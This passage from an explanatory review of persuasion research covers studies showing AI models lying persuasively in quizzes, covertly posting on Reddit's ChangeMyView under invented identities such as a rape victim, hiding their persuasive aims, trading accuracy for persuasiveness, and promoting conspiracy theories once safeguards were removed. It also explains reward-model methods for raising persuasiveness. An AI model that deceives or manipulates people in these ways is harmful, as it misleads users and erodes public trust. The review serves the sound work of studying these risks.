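Claude was more persuasive than people both when it told the truth and when it lied, but DeepSeek was clearly more persuasive only when it lied. The DeepSeek comparison is also weaker because the second experiment had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with those from the first.

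People who worked alone in the first experiment got about 70% of the questions right, so a persuader had much more room to mislead them than to help. The results therefore don't show that these models are better at lying than at telling the truth. The comparison with human persuaders is more informative. Claude's false arguments lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, about twice the 7.8 points lost to false arguments from people.

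Claude began the quiz about 13 points more persuasive than people, but its advantage shrank by roughly a point with each question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers followed Claude less often after they had been confident that it was wrong, but they showed no such change towards people.

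That is somewhat reassuring, although a persuader that lies half the time is fairly easy to catch. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if an assistant gave good advice for months and then lied once.

Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for people, so the experiment didn't separate skill from the amount written as well as the GPT-4 debates did. Liu and colleagues found some evidence that words expressing complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", made Claude more persuasive. But DeepSeek used such words more often and was less persuasive, so they can't fully explain Claude's persuasiveness.

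### Why the results disagree

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The studies included the GPT-4 debates and the original version of the quiz study. On average, models were more persuasive than people by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a topic where opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, this average difference is less than half a point.

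This means that the models were about as persuasive as people on average, not that they failed to persuade anyone. The results also varied a lot, and Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance.

The comparisons differed in whether participants could reply. Seven of the 12 used a single message, and five used a conversation, in which a persuader can respond to a participant's particular doubts. Hölbling and colleagues found that format made no clear difference when they examined it alone. When they considered format, model and topic together, AI did much better in conversations than with single messages. But in the same analysis GPT-3 came out as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. They warn that with so many factors and only 12 results, the analysis may be fitting noise.

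Researchers sometimes test the AI and the human in different formats. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots moved opinions on immigration by 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for a human advocate. But the chatbots held conversations while the advocate appeared in a video of 30 to 60 seconds, so the chatbots might have been more persuasive because they could reply.

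The results also depend on the topic and on how persuasion is measured. People lose little by changing their answer to a trivia question, while a political opinion may be part of how they see themselves. One study in the meta-analysis asked readers how effective they found messages about vaccination, which isn't the same as asking whether the messages changed their minds.

Most of the human opponents were members of the public, and some had more reason to make an effort than others. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) found that AI messages were as persuasive as those of laypeople on subjects such as a ban on assault weapons, but noted that political consultants might do better. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that newer models beat champion debaters and professional canvassers.

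The models in the meta-analysis ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer ones have surpassed all of them. The average is therefore a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026. The older models are more useful for judging whether persuasion comes early. GPT-3 wrote policy messages about as persuasive as a layperson's, although it was far too weak to break into a secure network or work alone for days. But this comparison uses an easier standard for persuasion than for hacking, since almost anyone can write a passable argument for a smoking ban and hardly anyone can break into a secure network. A model that only matched ordinary people at both would not be dangerous at either.

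## The covert experiment on Reddit's ChangeMyView

The people in these debates and quizzes knew they were taking part in research, and most did it for money. People argue for free on ChangeMyView, a forum with about 4 million members on the discussion site Reddit. Users post an opinion they hold and invite others to argue against it, and every direct reply has to challenge some part of that opinion. A poster who reconsiders because of a reply awards it a "delta", after the Greek letter that stands for change in mathematics.

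A poster can award a delta without fully changing their view. In one discussion, a poster proposed higher pay for teachers of subjects that schools struggle to staff. A commenter answered that this would cause resentment between departments and teach children that some subjects are worth less. The poster awarded a delta and thanked the commenter for raising factors the poster had ignored, but didn't go as far as dropping the proposal.

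Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the forum. They described the results in a short draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which they did not publish.

### How the accounts worked

The researchers assigned each post at random to one of three conditions:

- **Generic.** The models saw only the post.
- **Personalised.** The models also saw the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
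- **Community-aligned.** The researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

The first two conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1. For every post, the system wrote 16 replies, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply before one of the accounts posted it. This was typically about 15 minutes after the original post, because a faster reply might have looked suspicious or given the AI too much of a head start.

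The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. More than half of these later disappeared from the forum, which left 478 for the analysis.

| Condition | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99th | 98th |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98th | 96th |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88th | 75th |
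| Human replies | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | | |

The regular users had each posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The experts had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

The researchers reported rates, not the number of deltas, but if the three groups were about the same size, the accounts earned roughly 70 deltas on the 478 posts. Excluding deleted posts may have inflated the AI's rate relative to the human average, because the researchers did not say whether they also excluded them from that average. But even if no deleted post had produced a delta, 70 deltas on all 1,061 posts would be a rate of nearly 7%, more than twice the human rate.

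Personal details raised the rate by only 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. That fits the corrected result of the GPT-4 debates.

The community-aligned result is more surprising. The model earned about half as many deltas as the generic models, even though it was trained on winning comments. Unlike most text, ChangeMyView records which attempts at persuasion succeeded, so this training should have taught the model what works. Perhaps it learned to sound like an ordinary user, and ordinary users aren't very persuasive. However, the comparison is between a single model and a mixture of three, so the extra training may not be the cause.

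Some of the AI's advantage came from choosing among 16 drafts, as Burtell and Woodside had expected. Few people write 16 replies to a stranger's post and send the best one. The comparison with experts better shows how the system compares with people who try hard, and the system still did better than almost all of the experts.

The researchers described the 99th percentile as "critically approaching thresholds" that experts associate with existential risk from AI. That is a stretch, because about one regular user in a hundred persuades people at that rate, and those users aren't considered a threat to humanity. An AI could post far more often than they do, but the ranking doesn't measure how much anyone posts.

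### The invented identities and the ethics dispute

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators said they would have refused permission. On 26 April the moderators told users in an announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), which listed 13 AI accounts that were still active. Reddit had already removed others for breaking its terms of service.

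The accounts used invented personal histories. One posed as a rape victim, and others as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. In one comment, the supposed author said that a 22-year-old woman had abused him when he was 15. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harmful or unethical content before posting it, but these comments were still posted.

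The researchers argued that they couldn't have run the study if they had disclosed the AI, that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The moderators answered that users had come to argue with people, and had not agreed to take part in an experiment or to let a model search their old comments for clues to their ethnicity and politics. The moderators also said that the university's ethics commission had authorised "values based arguments", and that the researchers had switched to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting the commission again.

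The software developer Simon Willison was just as critical. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), he called the comments "grade A slop", though he acknowledged that researchers had at least reviewed them.

The commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised to scrutinise such studies more strictly, including by coordinating with communities beforehand. But it judged the risk of trauma or other harm to be minimal, and the university considered the findings too important to suppress. It still stood by its approval two days after the announcement, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The moderators objected that publication would encourage other researchers to run similar experiments.

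Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. By the time 404 Media ran *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university had said that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the researchers had carried out the work.

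The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had recently studied persuasion with arguments from the same forum without experimenting on anyone who hadn't consented. This is a good argument against the claim that researchers had no other way to study the subject, but a weaker one for calling the secret experiment redundant, because OpenAI's test could not show whether anyone changed their mind. The Zurich researchers could, for example, have recruited users who agreed in advance that some accounts they met over the next few months might be AI. Those users would have been more suspicious, but their suspicion might have faded over months of ordinary browsing.

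### OpenAI's offline test

OpenAI explained its method in the *o3-mini system card*, one of the reports on abilities and risks that it publishes with its models. The company collected old posts from ChangeMyView and replies that people had written. It then had its models reply to the same posts and asked human raters to score how persuasive each reply was from 1 to 5. The raters gave 3,000 scores.

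OpenAI used these scores to calculate the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human one, and called this the model's percentile. GPT-3.5, from 2022, was at the 38th percentile, so its replies usually scored lower than human ones. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, puts GPT-4o at about the 78th. In January 2025 OpenAI put GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all between the 80th and 90th percentiles. A month later, OpenAI's *Deep research system card* gave the same range for deep research, a system that searches the web and writes reports. None of them passed the 95th percentile, above which OpenAI would have called performance clearly superhuman.

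The test had contributed to OpenAI's formal risk ratings, but it was missing from the *GPT-4.5 system card*, which OpenAI published two days after the deep research system card. OpenAI said it was reconsidering its approach because the real-world risk depends not only on writing persuasive text but also on how people personalise and distribute it, and how often others see it.

### Why the two percentiles differ

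Linch compares the 78th percentile for GPT-4o with the 98th from Zurich, and suggests that the live experiment brought out much more of the model's ability. But the two percentiles measure different things, and the Zurich system was not just GPT-4o.

OpenAI compared single replies, whereas the Zurich researchers compared averages. The 98th percentile means that the AI's delta rate was higher than the personal delta rates of about 98% of regular users. A persuader can have a higher average than nearly everyone else and still lose many comparisons between single replies.

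A rough calculation puts the Zurich result on OpenAI's scale. Suppose that the persuasive strength of replies follows a bell curve, with the same spread for AI and people, and that a reply earns a delta whenever its strength passes a certain threshold. About 2.7% of human replies and 16.8% of generic AI replies pass it, so the average AI reply must be about one standard deviation stronger than the average human reply. A random AI reply would then be stronger than a random human one about 75% of the time. That is close to OpenAI's figure for GPT-4o, so the two results may be consistent.

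The match could be a coincidence, because the tests differed in other ways. OpenAI described its human examples as "existing persuasive human responses". If it chose replies that had earned deltas, its models were compared with much stronger comments than average. Its raters also may not have held the opinion in the post, and people more easily call an argument persuasive when it challenges somebody else's view. OpenAI used old discussions, which its models may have read in training along with the winning replies, while the Zurich accounts answered new posts.

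### How much the experiment shows

The Zurich experiment is more realistic than OpenAI's test or the paid studies. The posters had chosen the topics themselves, had no researcher to please, and weren't looking out for an AI. Participants in the GPT-4 debates usually recognised that their opponent was an AI when the researchers asked, but the Zurich team reported that no forum user raised the possibility that an AI had written the comments.

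Linch argues that the dishonesty adds to the realism, since anyone using AI to seize power or cause other serious harm would lie too. The invented identities show that models from 2024 could produce manipulative comments that passed as human in public. But the researchers didn't compare comments with and without made-up life stories, so nobody knows whether the lies earned extra deltas. Most of the AI's success could have come from ordinary arguments.

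People also come to ChangeMyView to have their views challenged, unlike the gatekeepers in the AI-box games, who had announced that nothing would persuade them. We can therefore infer little from an 18% success rate there about how well AI would persuade voters or prison guards. The willing audience doesn't explain why AI did better than people, though, because human commenters had the same audience.

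Deltas are a weak measure for a similar reason. A poster might award one for a clever point, or out of politeness, and return to the original view within days. Language models write with unusual courtesy and tidiness, so politeness may have helped them more than it helped people. The researchers did not follow up with the posters, and a single thread can't measure influence that builds up over time. A later experiment tested that kind of influence by hiding persuasion inside an everyday assistant.

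Some of the "human" accounts may also have been AI. If nobody spotted the Zurich accounts, other AI accounts could have gone unnoticed too. If those accounts were as persuasive as the Zurich ones, they raised the human average and made the AI's lead look smaller than it was, whereas low-quality spam would have made it look larger. The researchers also compared the AI with users' records from the year before the experiment, but ChatGPT was already widely available by then.

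The CMV Mod Team also questioned the design because it used several models for different jobs, which makes it hard to tell what produced the result. Other researchers would normally settle this by asking for the data, but the research team withdrew the work before releasing any. The moderators left the comments of the 13 surviving accounts online for a time, so outsiders could count the deltas those comments received. But they could not recover the comments of the accounts Reddit had removed, or find out which condition each reply belonged to.

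## Nineteen models compared for the source of the skill

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, was much larger than the Zurich experiment and, unlike it, varied the possible sources of an AI's persuasiveness separately. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue for 707 positions on British politics. Half of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

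The study consisted of three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. The researchers counted 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, and there were 42,357 individuals. Participants, all adults in the UK, rated a policy before and after chatting with a model. They could collect their fee after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The models had instructions to persuade participants without revealing this goal. People in the control group chatted about subjects such as cats or working from home.

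In the first experiment, GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points more in conversation than with a single 200-word message. Most of this advantage was gone a month later. Among people who answered again, the effect of the conversation had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and the effect of the message from 6.1 to 3.0.

### Isolating pretraining

Commercial models differ in both pretraining and post-training, and their developers keep much of the post-training secret. If a larger model persuades better, either stage could be the reason. The researchers therefore took ten models that had only been pretrained, from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 families. They trained all ten to chat on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations, which were not selected to teach persuasion. Any remaining differences should come mainly from pretraining.

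They measured the amount of pretraining by compute, the number of calculations it took. Their figures equal six times the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. For the smallest model, that is 6 × 0.5 billion × 2.4 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²¹ calculations. The table gives each model's compute as a multiple of the smallest model's, and each model's effect in percentage points.

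| Model and parameters | Tokens of text | Compute | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1 | 1.24 | −0.02 to 2.51 |
| Qwen 1.8 billion | 2.4 trillion | 4 | 1.68 | 0.52 to 2.83 |
| Qwen 4 billion | 2.4 trillion | 8 | 3.07 | 1.86 to 4.28 |
| Qwen 7 billion | 4 trillion | 23 | 5.44 | 4.45 to 6.42 |
| Qwen 14 billion | 4 trillion | 47 | 4.89 | 3.88 to 5.89 |
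| Llama 8 billion | 15 trillion | 100 | 5.24 | 4.20 to 6.29 |
| Qwen 32 billion | 4 trillion | 107 | 7.35 | 6.28 to 8.42 |
| Qwen 72 billion | 3 trillion | 180 | 6.26 | 5.13 to 7.38 |
| Llama 70 billion | 15 trillion | 875 | 7.95 | 6.80 to 9.10 |
| Llama 405 billion | 15 trillion | 5,063 | 8.70 | 8.09 to 9.31 |

With the same chat training, the smallest model may have had no effect on opinions, while the largest moved them by almost 9 points. On average, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points (95% confidence interval, 1.42 to 2.25).

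This is good evidence that pretraining supplies much of the skill, but some of what larger models gain from it may be the ability to hold a sensible conversation and get facts right, rather than rhetoric. In the smallest model, 40% of factual claims were accurate, compared with 74% in the largest. About 11% of the people assigned to the smallest model dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 3% for the largest.

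More text alone was not enough to make a model more persuasive, either. Llama 8B and Qwen 32B were trained with about the same compute. Llama was trained on almost four times as much text, but Qwen had four times as many parameters and was about 2 points more persuasive. The two families were also trained on different texts, so I wouldn't read much into one pair. A stricter test of the claim about language would pretrain two models of the same size, one on ordinary text and one on text without adverts, sermons and opinion columns. This study varied the amount of pretraining but did not remove particular kinds of text.

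### Why size mattered less for single messages

Three of the ten researchers had also worked on the earlier test of single political messages, in which each increase in model size added less persuasiveness than the one before. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, the first version of that work, reported in June 2024 that the most advanced models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The earlier team also measured whether each message was coherent and on topic. Once they adjusted for this, size and persuasiveness were no longer related, according to Bocconi University, where one member of that team works.

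The *Science* result also shows diminishing returns. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 1.83 points, going from 1 unit of compute to 10 takes 9 more units, and gaining the next 1.83 points takes another 90. The conversation study predicts that using ten times the compute of the leading models of early 2025 would add 1.6 points to an effect of about 10.6 points, and using a hundred times would add 3.2.

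Models seem to reach a ceiling sooner with single messages than in conversation. A fairly small model can write 200 readable words in favour of a policy, and a larger one can improve on them only a little. In conversation, a model also has to follow what the other person says, answer their particular objections and keep finding relevant facts, so larger models have more room to do better. This is a plausible explanation for the difference between the two studies, but they used different countries, issues and models, so they don't test it directly.

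### What developers' own training changes

Among models with their developers' own post-training, ten times the compute added only 0.32 points. The interval, from −1.18 to 1.85, is too wide to rule out a return almost as large as the one for the ten models above. xAI's Grok-3 probably used the most compute of any model in the study, but it moved opinions by 9.1 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 11.8 for a smaller model, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

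The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored only 8.6. As far as outsiders know, the two versions are the same size and differ only in post-training. In a direct comparison across all conditions, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive (2.9 to 4.1), more than the predicted gain from a hundred times the compute.

Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, or whether it meant to make the model more persuasive. The added persuasiveness could have been a side effect of training the model to please its users. That would fit Jones and Bergen's argument that human ratings reward answers that seem helpful, but also other explanations.

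### Training a model to persuade

The researchers tried two ways of deliberately making models more persuasive. The first was to have them imitate successful conversations. To find these, the researchers predicted each participant's final rating from their first rating, politics and other details, and kept the quarter of conversations after which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction. They then trained two Llama models on 9,270 of them. Persuasiveness rose by 0.26 points (−0.17 to 0.69), which could easily be chance.

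One likely reason is that a single success is weak evidence of the persuader's skill. Someone may move 20 points because the model argued well, or because they were already wavering or answered carelessly. The Zurich model that learned from winning comments also did poorly. These failures are some evidence against the idea that models become persuasive by copying people who succeed, although pretraining involves far more examples.

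The second method used a reward model, a separate model that predicts how well a reply will work:

1. The researchers gathered 56,283 earlier conversations along with the change of opinion that followed each one.
2. They cut every conversation into partial ones, ending after the first turn, the second turn and so on.
3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict how far the person would have moved by the end. To keep it from memorising quirks of the data, they also had it predict other things, such as the person's next message.
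4. In a new conversation, the persuader drafted 12 replies to each message from the participant, or 20 in the third experiment.
5. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

The method depends on the drafts differing from each other. If their persuasiveness follows a bell curve and the reward model ranks them perfectly, the best of 12 will be about 1.6 standard deviations better than the average draft, and the best of 20 about 1.9. If the drafts are nearly identical, the standard deviation is tiny, and so is the gain.

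The table shows effects in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The reward model added 2.32 points (1.89 to 2.75) for the two Llama models but only 0.63 (0.21 to 1.05) for commercial models, perhaps because the commercial models' drafts were more alike.

| Persuader | Alone | With the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 5.9 (5.1 to 6.8) | 9.0 (8.1 to 9.9) |
| Llama 405B | 7.6 (6.9 to 8.4) | 9.8 (9.0 to 10.5) |
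| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.6 (7.3 to 9.8) | 8.4 (7.1 to 9.7) |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 (9.7 to 11.4) | 11.8 (10.9 to 12.7) |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 (10.9 to 12.6) | 12.7 (11.9 to 13.6) |

With the reward model, Llama 8B became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It was also more persuasive than Llama 405B was without the reward model, although the larger model had used about 50 times as much compute. Hackenburg told the University of Oxford (2025) that very small, widely available models can be fine-tuned to match massive commercial ones.

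The small model did not match the March 2025 version of GPT-4o on its own. Fine-tuning Llama 8B by imitation raised it only to 6.7 points. It reached 9.0 when a fine-tuned GPT-4o chose its replies, so the complete system was not small. A small reward model might have done as well, but the researchers didn't test one.

At the hourly rate Barnes assumed in 2021, the method's 56,283 ten-minute conversations would still cost less than $200,000, a tiny fraction of the $100 million she imagined a developer spending. Developers may be able to avoid even that expense. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) train persuaders against a language model that plays the person. At every turn, they read off what the simulated person believes and use it to reward the persuader. Unlike choosing between drafts, this changes the persuader itself,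 but it may learn what convinces a simulation rather than people.

### How much comes from each stage

In *How do AI models persuade?*, its summary of the study, AISI says that post-training matters more than scale. That is right about the next step for a developer that already has a leading model, because changing the post-training can add 3.5 points at the same model size, while ten times the compute might add 1.6.

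Pretraining contributes substantially to the skill. Across the ten models with identical post-training, more pretraining raised the effect from 1.2 points to 8.7. The reward model added about 2 or 3 points, and it could only choose among replies the persuader could already write. The researchers didn't try it on the half-billion-parameter Qwen, but it probably wouldn't have helped much there, because it would have been choosing among 12 confused replies.

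The results support a modest version of the claim about language. A model with enough pretraining on text can shift political opinions after ordinary chat training, with no special training in persuasion. Optimising it for persuasion makes it more persuasive, and can make up for a large difference in model size.

### Instructions and personal details

The researchers also gave the models one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The basic one told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and the others described a strategy. Across all experiments, the instruction to present facts and evidence worked best, scoring 2.29 points above the basic one (1.84 to 2.75). The next best, which let the model mix strategies, scored 1.37 points above the basic one (0.92 to 1.81).

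These are the results of the third experiment, which used only commercial models:

| Instruction | Effect compared with the basic instruction | Fact-checkable claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Present facts and evidence | +2.8 (1.9 to 3.7) | 21.8 |
| Mix strategies freely | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.8) | 12.4 |
| Argue like a professional debater | +1.2 (0.2 to 2.1) | 12.8 |
| Basic instruction | 0 | 4.3 |
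| Tell stories | −0.8 (−1.7 to 0.1) | 6.9 |
| Stress that other people agree | −0.9 (−1.8 to 0.0) | 12.0 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −1.8 (−2.8 to −0.9) | 2.1 |
| Listen first, then argue | −3.5 (−4.4 to −2.6) | 2.4 |

Political campaigners have used listening and moral appeals with some success, so these results may be due more to the use of AI than to the strategies. People may not feel that a machine understands them, and a model that spends several turns asking questions has fewer turns left for arguments.

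The storytelling instruction was to describe someone the model had recently spoken to online, which in practice meant inventing that person. Across all experiments, models given this instruction were no more persuasive than models given the basic one. This is a small reason to doubt that made-up life stories earned the Zurich accounts many deltas on ChangeMyView, although readers there thought a real person was telling the stories.

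Personal details made little difference. The researchers tried giving models the participant's initial rating and reasons, training them on conversations that included such details, and letting the reward model use age, politics and other information. Together these methods added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64), and none added as much as 1 point.

Two smaller studies had found no clear benefit from tailoring messages. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested written messages that GPT-4 tailored to individual readers, and the other study was *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025). Studies without tens of thousands of participants can easily miss an effect as small as 0.43 points. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for conversation over a generic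 message, which the *Science* study contradicts.

Tailoring helps only if different people respond to different arguments, and these results suggest that they mostly respond to the same ones. But in the conversation experiments, even a model without personal details could adapt to what the participant wrote. Those experiments therefore measure the benefit of knowing about someone in advance, not the full benefit of adapting to them.

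### The number of claims

The researchers think the main mechanism is information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. GPT-4o counted 466,769 claims in total, and its counts on a sample of messages agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. Across the eight instructions, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, though the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38).

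The number of claims explains an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, and 75% for commercial models. Suppose people's starting views explain 70% of the variation in their final ratings, and adding everything about the condition, such as the model and its instructions, raises this to 72%. If adding only the expected number of claims instead raises it to 70.88%, then claims account for 0.88 of the 2 points, or 44%. The figure measures differences between versions of the AI, not why a particular person changed their mind.

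Hackenburg and colleagues later found a similar link in their contest with expert persuaders, for both the humans and the AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused one of the *Science* study's persuasion instructions with a newer model, which made about 2.0 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.7 in the earlier study. That average includes some very weak models, so the comparison exaggerates how much the best models have changed.

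However, the evidence that the claims themselves cause the persuasion is incomplete. The researchers assigned instructions at random, but the instruction to use facts also told the model to explain things simply, use analogies and correct misconceptions, so it changed more than the number of facts. Models that stressed other people's agreement made nearly three times as many claims as models with the basic instruction, and were slightly less persuasive. Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation when told to use facts, more than any other model, but it moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 15.5 for GPT-4.5, which made 22 claims. The content of the claims and how well the model uses them must also matter. Longer replies also have room for more claims. *Just the Facts* (2026) addressed this problem in a later experiment on conspiracy beliefs by asking for fewer facts in one condition and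 shorter replies in another.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The models' claims were mostly true. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each one from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and 81% scored above 50. But several things that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

- When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions.
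- That version was also less accurate overall than the August 2024 one, by about 12.5 percentage points.
- The reward model lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by 2.2 points (1.3 to 3.1).

Persuasiveness and accuracy don't always conflict. Among the ten models with the same post-training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Imitation made the Llama models 4.9 points more accurate without making them clearly more persuasive.

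False claims might make models more persuasive, or they might only be a by-product of making so many claims. AISI suggests that models run out of reliable facts and start to use weaker ones. The researchers found some support for this. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. Llama 405B was also 0.7 points less persuasive when told to make up information than when told to use facts, though this difference could be chance (−1.7 to 0.3).

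The second test is weaker than it sounds because the instruction to fabricate lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 points. In Anthropic's 2024 study, arguments were most persuasive when the model was free to invent facts and sources, so it was still unclear whether fabrication makes AI more persuasive. Later experiments on conspiracy theories tested more directly how well AI can persuade people of false claims.

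The best strategy in the *Science* study looks more like rational persuasion than like playing on people's emotions, which suggests that AI persuasion isn't simply manipulation. But the models hid their goal, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing an intent to persuade reduces persuasion. People also can't check 25 claims in nine minutes. When told to use facts, the March version of GPT-4o made roughly 17 accurate claims and 11 inaccurate ones per conversation, while the August version made about 9 and 2. Participants said they had learned more from the March version (80 out of 100, compared with 72). It had given them more true information, but also several times as much false information.

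Finally, the researchers estimated the persuasive effect of combining the most effective model, training and instructions. It was 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for a typical condition, and about 26 points among people who had initially disagreed with the policy. These conversations averaged 22.5 claims, 30% of which were inaccurate. Participants were paid to take part, though, and the researchers don't know how many people would sit through a long political argument full of factual claims in their own time.

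## Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The policies in the British study were matters of opinion, so a person whose mind was changed by a model was not obviously better or worse informed. Most conspiracy theories are false, so they are a better test of whether AI persuasion favours the truth. Their believers also have a reputation for resisting evidence. One popular explanation is that people believe these theories to satisfy psychological needs that facts don't meet, such as a wish for certainty or control.

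### Talking believers out of a theory

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts had failed because they were too general. Two people can believe that the US government arranged the attacks of 11 September 2001 for quite different reasons, and a standard leaflet may not address either of them. A language model can respond to whatever evidence a person brings up. The first of their two main experiments went like this:

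1. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it.
2. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence, and the participant rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers dropped anyone who rated it below 50.
3. A random 60% of participants discussed the theory with the model, which had their rating and their evidence and tried to talk them out of it. The rest had a control conversation.
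4. After three exchanges, which took about eight minutes, everyone rated the theory again.

Participants knew they were talking to an AI. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment (95% confidence interval, 13.8 to 19.7) and by 12.3 points more in the second (10.1 to 14.7). The widely quoted figure of 20% is the fall as a share of the starting belief, so someone who began at 80 would typically end near 64. In the first experiment, most people who discussed their theory still leaned towards believing it afterwards, but about 27% ended up below 50, compared with 2% of the control group.

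Two months later, average belief was still within about 2 points of where the conversation had left it. By contrast, GPT-4o's effect on British policy opinions shrank by more than half within a month. Perhaps someone who learns that a piece of evidence is wrong has little reason to trust it again, while a policy opinion depends on a balance of considerations that later conversations can change.

The model was also mostly honest when it persuaded people. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims true and the rest misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. *Just the Facts* varied the conversation in an experiment with 1,297 people, and the persuasive effect held under most of the changes.

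In June 2026, *Science* attached an expression of concern to the 2024 paper. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data on 2,044 people, down from 2,190, and still reported a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The effects given above in points are the originally published figures. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist, said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

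GPT-4 Turbo's training data probably included many rebuttals of famous conspiracy theories. Some of the same researchers later studied theories about events still in the news (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, 2026). Chatbots could counter those too (Uko, *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, 2026). This suggests that the skill isn't limited to repeating decades-old rebuttals.

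### Talking undecided people into one

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI can also promote conspiracy theories, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. An automated fact check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

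The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had trained to stop refusing requests, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. In the other three experiments, they allowed the models to invent evidence. The table gives the average change in points, with 95% confidence intervals.

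| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 (12.2 to 15.1) | 12.1 (10.1 to 14.1) |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 (10.3 to 13.4) | 12.9 (10.8 to 15.0) |
| GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | 4.6 (2.5 to 6.6) | 11.0 (8.7 to 13.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 (19.9 to 26.4) | 17.1 (12.8 to 21.4) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 (11.1 to 21.2) | 25.3 (19.4 to 31.1) |
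| Grok 4 | 20.9 (17.2 to 24.5) | 18.5 (14.1 to 22.9) |

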